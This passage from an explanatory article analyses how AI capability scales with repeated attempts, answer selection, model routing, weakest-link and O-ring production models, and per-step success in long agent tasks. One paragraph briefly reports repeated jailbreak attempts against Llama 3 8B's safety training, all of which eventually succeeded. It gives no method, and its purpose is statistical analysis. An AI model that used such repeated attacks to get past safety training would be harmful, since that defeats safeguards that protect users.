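A simple case shows how. Suppose the problems in a benchmark have single-attempt success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is

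$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

| Attempts | Failure, $p=0.5$ | Failure, $p=0.1$ | Failure, $p=0.01$ | Average failure, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 39% | 91% | 10% |
| 99 | about 0 | 0.003% | 37% | 1% |
| 999 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

The failure rate on each of the three individual problems eventually falls to almost zero, but the average failure rate falls only about tenfold per row. After 99 attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easy and moderately hard problems, and most of the remaining failures come from problems with success rates of around 1% or less. More attempts solve those, leaving even harder problems.

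Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of problems with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts falls as $k^{-b}$. The converse also holds under mild conditions. The even spread is the case $b = 1$. With $b = 0.5$, more of the problems are nearly impossible, and ten times as many attempts cut failures by a factor of only about 3.2. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had earlier derived a power law by assuming that problem difficulty followed a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

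An exception supports this explanation. When attackers repeatedly tried to get past the safety training of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the average rate at which it resisted them fell faster than any power law. Every prompt worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the decline.

The same reasoning can help with forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated $b$ from the spread of single-attempt success rates instead of fitting a line to average coverage. On simulated data, this reduced the relative error by roughly a factor of ten. A developer who wants to know what a model could do with thousands of attempts should therefore examine the problems it almost never solves, because a benchmark average doesn't show how many there are.

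### Having a right answer and choosing it

The main objection to the coverage model is that a system can produce a right answer and still return a wrong one. Brown and colleagues treat "precision", the ability to pick out correct attempts, as a separate requirement from coverage. Their research group, Stanford Scaling Intelligence, says that in software repair, high coverage leads to a high success rate only if the system can select a correct solution.

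The gap can be very large. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics without an automatic checker. To choose among its answers, they tried majority voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers.

| Attempts per problem | At least one correct | Chosen answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

The right-hand column shows results for the selection method that improved most. Increasing the number of attempts a hundredfold raised coverage by more than 15 points, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers by less than one point.

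Newer models haven't closed this gap. In Pappu and Suzgun's 2026 experiment, the team working on knowledge and logic often failed to choose the right answer even when one of its discussions had produced it.

More attempts don't help majority voting much because the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, a larger sample makes the vote more likely to choose it. Voting succeeds on problems where the right answer is the most common one, but the extra coverage comes mainly from problems where it is rare.

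An imperfect checker has a similar limit. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the system submits the first answer that the checker accepts, the chance that it is right is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000 raises coverage of this problem from 63% to more than 99.9%, but the accuracy of the submitted answer stays at about 17%. Reducing the checker's false acceptance rate to 0.5% would raise accuracy to 67%. Harder problems need a stricter checker because a smaller share of the attempts are right.

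With a fully reliable checker, the gap disappears. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so a system can generate thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. For software, unit tests run the code and compare its behaviour with what the programmer wanted. The rise from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite counts as improved performance because unit tests could be used to select the solutions. But the same tests also graded those solutions, so the measured gap had to be zero. A programmer fixing a new bug may have no such tests, or may have tests that some bad fixes would pass.

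Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated what perfect selection would be worth with 21 models and 16 benchmarks. If model $l$ has probability $\pi_l$ of solving a problem, and each model gets $k$ attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$1 - \prod_l (1-\pi_l)^k.$$

They concluded that the best selection across models and attempts would cut errors by 82% relative to each benchmark's best single model. This calculation assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing, so it measures the possible improvement rather than the performance of any real system. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that builds model routers and would benefit if the possible improvement were large.

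### Choosing a model before it answers

A checker chooses among finished answers, so the system must generate all of them first. A router avoids this by choosing a model from the question alone. It would reach the at-least-one-correct bound if it always picked a model that would answer correctly when one was available.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared this ideal with real routers. They ran 13 flagship models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten benchmarks, and 20 small open models on fifteen. Because the two groups answered different questions, the rows below shouldn't be compared with each other.

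| Average accuracy (%) | Best single model | Best router | Best model for each benchmark | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 66.0 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 85.7 |
| Small models | 68.0 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 91.6 |

An ideal router would have gained about 20 points over the best flagship model and 24 over the best small one. The best real routers gained 2.6 and 3.9 points, or 13% and 17% of the possible gain. They did slightly worse than a rule that used hindsight to pick one model for each benchmark.

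This suggests that routers mostly learn which models are good at which subjects. They can do that well when the differences are large. On software repair, GPT-5 scored 16.7% in this test and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3%. The best router scored 35.2%, nearly matching Claude Sonnet 4. However, 66% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models, and the router was poor at predicting which model would solve a given problem.

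A router can do worse than its best member. OpenRouter's automatic router, a commercial product, averaged 49.7% on the nine benchmarks it could run, while GPT-5, one of the models it could have chosen, averaged about 65.6% alone. The router cost about 23% less.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *The Routing Plateau*, which tested 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. An ideal router would have beaten the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points, but the best real routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the ideal. The leading methods performed almost equally well, and they always included a simple one that looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

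Questions that only a few models could answer made up between 8.5% and 43% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, but accounted for 53% to 81% of the loss. The right choice for these questions is often a model that is weaker overall, but the routers kept choosing the strong ones. Two good routers could disagree on up to 70% of the questions and still have nearly the same accuracy, because each got about the same number of the disputed questions right.

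Lu and colleagues expanded one training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger text encoder and retrained the routers end to end. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 points and remained more than 13 points below the ideal. They suggest giving routers part of each model's attempt, since a question's wording may not reveal where a particular model will go wrong. This would make routing more like checking and require some of the same extra computation.

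### How much of the gap is luck?

The at-least-one-correct bound also includes successes that no router could have predicted. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem. If each tries once, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. But a router that has to choose one model beforehand will succeed only 50% of the time, because neither model is the better choice.

Fowler and colleagues therefore define the ideal instead as the model with the highest true chance of success on each question. They took ten samples from each model and corrected for lucky results, which had inflated the accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%. After the correction, ideal routing raised average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. They report this as a 54% reduction in errors, which is the average of the reductions on each benchmark. Benchmarks where the best model already made few errors raise that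 average. With the 16 benchmarks weighted equally, total errors fell by about 36%.

The share of the gap due to luck depends heavily on the pool of models. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) examined five versions of one vision-language model that differed only in their random training seed. Sampling noise reproduced about 85% of the apparent gap. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, took ten answers from each of nine different models and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were. About 93% of the gap remained, so the differences between those models were mostly stable.

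A stable difference between members may still be impossible to predict from the question. In *VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for routing between video generators, researchers picked the best option for each prompt on one random seed and scored it on another. About 47% of the apparent advantage remained on the second seed, and some of that was predictable from the prompt. The same analysis of twelve closed models in the existing benchmark RewardBench found almost no predictable specialisation. The researchers attribute the contrast to the video pool's mix of cheap and expensive settings, since it is sometimes possible to tell from a prompt whether the cheap one is good enough.

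*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. A pool may contain complementary right answers even if no rule can pick them out. Routers do better where specialisation is predictable. In a control experiment by Cakiroglu and colleagues, a router recovered about half of the ideal gain. If part of the gap in the flagship test was luck, the routers in that test captured more than 13% of the gain that any router could have achieved.

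These results weaken the coverage model most for groups of similar general-purpose models. They are less of a problem for patchwork AGI if its members differ in obvious ways. If only one agent can run code or read a private database, an orchestrator can send it that work without predicting small differences in accuracy.

### When orchestration is worth having

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, show that orchestration, or choosing which agent to use, helps only if agents differ in performance or cost. They measure its value as the accuracy from always picking the best agent for each kind of question, divided by the accuracy from picking agents at random.

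The three cases they describe are easy to reproduce with two agents and a test that is half mathematics and half law. The scores here are invented, and the mathematics score comes first.

| Case | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Random choice | Best single agent | Best agent for each subject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| One dominates | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
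| Different strengths | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.29 |

The ratio is above one when one agent dominates, but only because choosing at random is a poor alternative. In that case, a user who knows which agent is best gains no accuracy from a router. When the agents have different strengths, the router beats both by 20 points. The mix of questions also matters, since an agent's legal skills don't help if every question is about mathematics. In simulations, Fowler and colleagues found that the advantage of ideal routing grew almost steadily as the questions covered a wider range of topics.

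Orchestration can save money even when one agent can do everything the others can, because a cheaper agent may be good enough for the easier questions. The best router tested by Li, Zhang and colleagues matched GPT-5's average accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Repeated attempts with a cheap model can also save money if the answers are easy to check. In Brown and colleagues' software tests, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Such savings let the same budget pay for more attempts, but they don't give the members new skills.

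## The view that the weakest necessary part sets the limit

When every part of a task is essential, doing one part well may not make up for doing another badly. A financial report with excellent prose and wrong totals is still a bad report. If all capability worked this way, a developer could show that a system fell below a threshold by finding one necessary part of the task that it did poorly.

Economists apply the phrase "weak link" to at least three functions. A Leontief function is a strict minimum, so if two wheels and one frame make one bicycle, a third wheel adds nothing. A function with a low elasticity of substitution lets strong parts make up for weak ones, but only a little. An O-ring function multiplies the qualities of the parts.

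Without agent C, the team from the first section scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 on its four steps, and the weakest step is calculation. In the table, a harmonic mean, which has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, represents low substitution.

| Way of combining the parts | Now | One good part rises to 1.0 | Weak part rises to 0.4 | All good parts rise to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
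| Low elasticity | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| O-ring product | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Plain average | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The strict minimum is the only rule under which the good parts have no effect. If the abilities are multiplied instead, perfecting the three good parts raises the result from 0.22 to 0.30, a gain of more than a third, even though calculation, the weakest part, does not improve. A developer who monitored only the weakest part would miss this gain.

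The product's elasticity is one, which is not low. A 10% improvement in any part raises the whole by 10%. The weak part matters more only because it has more room to improve. For example, calculation can double from 0.3 to 0.6, but a part already at 0.9 cannot double. The weak part sets a ceiling only because quality cannot exceed 1; without that cap, good enough writing could make up for any amount of bad calculation.

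A low elasticity limits total output even when other inputs can grow without limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, imagine an economy in which the output of every task but one becomes infinite. If the elasticity is below one, total output rises only to the level of the remaining task. They call these limiting tasks weak links in Kremer's sense, although Kremer's own function multiplies its inputs.

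Elasticities of substitution can also differ within one economy. In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, the inputs to production are complements, so a problem anywhere in a production chain can cut output sharply. But consumers substitute easily between finished goods, so income depends disproportionately on the highest levels of productivity. An agent system would have a similar structure if every step of a method were essential but the system could choose among several methods.

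### Kremer's O-ring theory

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the accident to introduce a model of production in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product.

Kremer defines a worker's quality $q$ as the share of the product's full value that, on average, survives that worker's task. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or work that always costs it 5% of its value. Leaving out capital, a product with full value $V$ and $n$ tasks has an expected value of

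$$y = V q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n.$$

The gain from a small improvement in task $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial q_i} = V \prod_{j \neq i} q_j.$$

This expression doesn't contain $q_i$. It depends only on the other tasks, and it rises with the quality of each of them:

$$\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial q_i \, \partial q_j} = V \prod_{k \neq i,j} q_k > 0.$$

This is why bringing in agent C added 44 percentage points to a team whose other three steps were at 0.9. If those steps had been at 0.5, the same improvement in calculation would have added only 7.5 points.

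Firms with good workers therefore gain most from hiring another good worker, and they can outbid other firms. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the workers are sorted by quality, so that one firm hires the two better workers and the other hires the two worse, total output is $0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06$. If each firm hires one of each, total output is $0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90$. For any two qualities $a$ and $b$, sorting raises total output by $a^2 + b^2 - 2ab = (a-b)^2$.

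Under the strongest-member model, mixing is better instead. If each firm were as good as its better worker, the sorted firms would produce $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$ and the mixed firms $0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$. A developer who could afford only a few copies of an expensive model would therefore do better to put them in one system if the parts' abilities multiply, but to spread them across several systems if one good member is enough.

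Kremer also considers tasks done in sequence, where workers can spot a mistake and stop. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. The best workers go last because a late mistake destroys more work. If two steps have success rates of 50% and 90%, both succeed 45% of the time in either order, but putting the weaker step first means that half of the attempts stop before the second step begins.

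The theory fits several facts about labour markets. For instance, secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, as they would if banks matched good secretaries with good bankers. Kremer accepts that each of these facts may have other causes, so they support the theory but don't test it directly.

Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality, so that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, applies poorly to AI. Repeated attempts by a mediocre model raise the quality of the result if the system can recognise a right answer.

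### When effort moves to the remaining tasks

Kremer takes each worker's quality as given. In practice, quality often depends on how much time the worker has, and a machine that takes over one task frees time for the worker's other tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this "focus" mechanism to the O-ring function.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* works through the algebra. A job has $n$ tasks, and the worker divides $h$ hours among them. Each hour adds $a$ to a task's quality, and the qualities multiply. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality $\theta$. If machines take over $k$ tasks, output changes from

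$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n \quad \text{to} \quad \theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Let $m = ah/n$ be the worker's original quality at each task. As long as the worker keeps at least one task, output rises when

$$\frac{\theta}{m} > \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}.$$

The right-hand side is below one, so a machine can raise output even if it is worse than the worker at the task it takes over. In a four-task job, a machine that takes over one task needs only 42% of the worker's original quality to keep output the same, because the worker's other three tasks each improve by a third. Under a strict minimum, the machine's task would be the weakest, and output would fall to 42% of its old level.

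The model also explains why firms may adopt machines in bundles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four-task job at first produces output worth 1 and each machine costs 2 to rent. The table shows the value of output minus rent.

| Machine quality, relative to the worker's original quality | No machines | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.84 | −0.68 |
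| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.76 | 0.91 |

As machine quality gradually improves, the firm goes straight from using no machines to using two. It does best with none at a relative quality of 1.1 and with two at 1.2, where a single machine would still be worse than none. The second machine is worth more than the first because it multiplies an output that the first has already raised.

*Workflows and Automation* finds a similar pattern for a different reason. Doing one task can make workers better at related ones, so they keep doing some tasks that machines could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore has little or no effect on output, while automating the rest has a larger effect.

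The focus effect is strongest when quality grows in proportion to time, as it does in this model. Success rates cannot keep growing this way, because a step that already works 90% of the time cannot improve by a third. In an agent system, the resource shifted to the remaining steps could be computing budget or a human reviewer's attention, and how much it helps would depend on how those steps respond to it.

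### Why AI may get a step that people do better

Firms sometimes have a reason to give AI even its weakest step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, all of which the firm needs. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last output. If the check finds a failure, AI repeats the whole run. When one round of prompting and checking takes time $t$ and the steps succeed independently with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_r$, the expected time is

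$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_r}.$$

The model thus combines a strict minimum with a product. The firm needs one of every step for each unit of output, but success rates multiply within a run. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | One round of prompting and checking | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
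| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to a person and the last to AI, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three in one run, it succeeds only 26% of the time and needs about four attempts. But each attempt requires only the 4 units for checking the last step, so the expected total is 15.6.

The middle step goes to AI because it sits between the first step, which is slow to do by hand but reliable for AI, and the check at the end. Automating it with the last step alone would not be worthwhile, because that pair would take 14.8 in one run, compared with 10.4 if a person did the middle step.

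Because a person catches every failure, a step that fails 70% of the time adds to the cost of the finished product but doesn't limit its quality. With a less reliable check, the weak step would affect quality too. If the person accepted 5% of wrong outputs, about one in eight of the results accepted from the three-step run would be wrong. If AI did only the last step and the person made no mistakes in the others, fewer than one in 100 accepted results would be wrong.

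This model also implies that better AI never makes the best arrangement take longer, but that the time saved by each further improvement rises and falls. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues let general AI quality $\alpha$ rise from 0 to 1, with success rates of $\alpha^{11}$ on the hard step and $\alpha$ on the easy one. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI, so improvements save nothing. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step, and each improvement saves less than the one before. Just below the upper threshold, another 0.01 of quality saves about 0.05 units of time. Just above it, where AI does both steps, the same improvement saves more than 1.2 units.

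The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a task has four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly, and doing them all by hand takes 28 units. If the two kinds of step alternate, AI isn't worth using. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, it can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24.

### Where people already use AI

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two datasets. The first combined O\*NET, a US database of occupations and their tasks, with the Anthropic Economic Index, which records actual AI use by matching conversations with the chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. They asked GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in order. The second dataset consisted of 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had already ordered.

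The steps AI performed came in longer runs than chance would produce, but the runs were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. In the occupations, AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. In comparisons of similar occupations or similar types of task, the difference was 4 to 6 points, and whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference.

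The prediction about scattered steps had mixed results. Business processes whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used AI for a smaller share of their steps, even after accounting for the number of suitable steps. The researchers detected no such effect in the occupations, possibly because a language model had guessed the order of the tasks. The business data were also limited, because the researchers gave each step the label of the most similar O\*NET task, and only 4% of the steps were marked as done by AI.

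These associations fit the idea that neighbouring steps affect each other. They don't show whether anyone let AI run several steps without a check, because the data label tasks one at a time. The data also don't measure the quality of the finished work, so they can't show whether a weak step lowered it.

### How far uneven models fall

Fourati's "coherence" score summarises how well a model does as its weaknesses count for more. It is the average of the model's power mean over every exponent from 1 (the plain average) down to −1 (the harmonic mean).

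| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

The ten underlying ability scores come from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which gives GPT-5 a slightly different average of 57%. Fourati also simulates a model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of zero on storing long-term memories. This adds only three points to the plain average but would raise the geometric mean (exponent 0) from 16% to about 55%, though the size of that increase depends on the tiny number used in place of the zero.

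A second test used 17 benchmarks and four models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro had the best coherence score, 67%. The three standard means, calculated from the scores that Fourati lists, show how much further the other models fall:

| Model | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
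| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 |

GPT-5.1 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain average but lower on the other two means. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on how much the chosen mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses.

Much of the fall comes from one benchmark, MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems on which every model scored lowest. Without it, GPT-5.1's harmonic mean would be about 28 instead of 11. A low score on such a test may reflect the test's difficulty more than a weakness that would harm performance on other tasks. The weakest-link model applies only to parts that a task needs, and few tasks need competition mathematics at this level.

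Newer models have overtaken these four. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 on the capability index of the research organisation Epoch AI, compared with 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. But a single index cannot show whether a model's weakest abilities improved along with the rest.

### Ways around a weak part

The simplest way for builders of agent systems to deal with a weak component is to replace it. An agent that is bad at arithmetic will do badly on a component test of arithmetic, but the system may still do well if it includes a calculator. As with routing, the minimum should therefore be taken over the best available way of doing each part, rather than over the components that were tested. Jones and Tonetti treat technical progress in a similar way, as a change in how a necessary task is done. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have done it by hand, then with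 an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by GPS.

Builders can also give a weak part more resources, such as time or repeated attempts. As the models above show, this works only if the extra effort improves quality or a check catches the failures. Builders can instead redesign the work so that it no longer needs the weak part. For example, a model that cannot store long-term memories can still do a job that fits in a single session.

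A component's failure on a test is weak evidence that the whole system is safe, because the system may have another way to do the part that the component failed. The evidence is stronger if the developer has looked for other ways and found none. It weakens again if users can later add tools that the developer didn't test.

### Measuring substitution in AI research

How far one input can replace another is hard to measure, even when the answer matters a lot. For example, AI research needs both cognitive labour (the thinking that researchers do) and computing power for experiments. If AI systems could supply huge amounts of that labour, a fixed supply of computing power might still hold research back, depending on how far the labour can replace computing power.

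The elasticity strongly affects how much extra labour helps. Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, effective research input roughly doubles and can never exceed 2, however much labour is added. With an elasticity of 2, it grows about thirtyfold and has no upper limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a firm keeps its costs as low as possible, then

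$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right),$$

where $K$ is research computing power, $L$ is labour, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of computing power. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using much more of it per employee, the elasticity $\sigma$ is high.

This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of experiments a firm could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a strict minimum. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper, while the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

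Both estimates are uncertain because the data cover only 27 combinations of firm and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power. They assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that this assumption, which holds the number of full-size experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong.

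Researchers could partly replace computing power with better experiment design, by choosing their tests more carefully or learning from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, a firm could run a thousand small experiments with the computing power needed for one large one. But a one-off gain like this doesn't change the elasticity, so the bottleneck would return unless AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

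### The same dispute about whole economies

Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity well below one), so human work, which improves slowly, holds back output even after machines take over most tasks. When they simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. They describe these figures as preliminary.

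*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to an earlier draft, objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, when firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. It also suggests that the model include AI workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. The essay doesn't model either change, so it gives no estimate of how much sooner the bottlenecks would disappear.

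## The view that success multiplies across steps

Under the chain model, unlike the weakest-link model, a task can be too hard just because it is long, even for an agent that does each step well. If the chain model held exactly, a developer could test an agent on single steps and calculate the longest task it would finish.

### From one step to many

When every step has the same per-step success $p$, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is $p^n$. If a user requires a success rate of at least $s$, the task can have $n$ steps only if

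$$p^n \ge s, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ln p \ge \ln s.$$

Since $\ln p$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the longest possible task has

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. This is the agent's horizon.

| Per-step success | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 6.6 steps | 2.1 steps |
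| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.60 lengthens the 50% horizon only from 1 step to 1.4, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lengthens it from 34 steps to 69.

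Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. To double a one-step horizon five times, an agent must raise its per-step success rate from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain is smaller than the last, but each doubles the length of task the agent can finish.

If success multiplies across steps, a single step with a 50% success rate lowers the overall rate as much as 693 steps at 99.9% each. An agent may therefore gain more from avoiding one hard step than from shortening a long run of easy ones.

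### A running total

The derivation assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens when real models repeat a simple step many times. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

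This design separates execution from planning. The researchers supplied the plan (which word to look up next) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only had to carry out the steps. They counted a step as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A task counted as correct only if the model had made no mistakes so far.

The first models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake, even though their first-turn scores were almost the same.

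Step accuracy fell as the task went on, possibly because the model's context grew longer or because it contained the model's earlier errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Both causes mattered. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1. Accuracy fell further as Sinha and colleagues added errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was error-free, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

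Under the strict chain model, self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of finishing, because the history contains no errors until the first one, and at that point the task has already failed. Self-conditioning matters when an agent can repair its mistakes, because making one mistake raises the chance of another just when the agent needs to recover. The model's assumption of constant per-step success fails because per-step accuracy declines even when the history contains no errors.

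### What reasoning changed

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In models that did not reason, removing the history also reduced the effect, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

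Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not get past six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

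If every step in that test was equally reliable, GPT-5's per-step success rate was about 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about 99.81%. This difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length. A test of single steps would need thousands of questions to detect such a small difference in per-step success.

Adding numbers is much simpler than most real tasks, which may allow several plans and offer chances to undo mistakes. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of agents. A builder can try to raise per-step success by taking a vote at each step, but this works only if the voters do not share errors.

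### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. This measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

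Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain model to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next human-minute of work is always the same if it has not failed yet. If $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

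$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The steps within a task can differ in length and difficulty, as long as equal stretches of human time carry the same risk of failure.

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon ($\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$), the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long.

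| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
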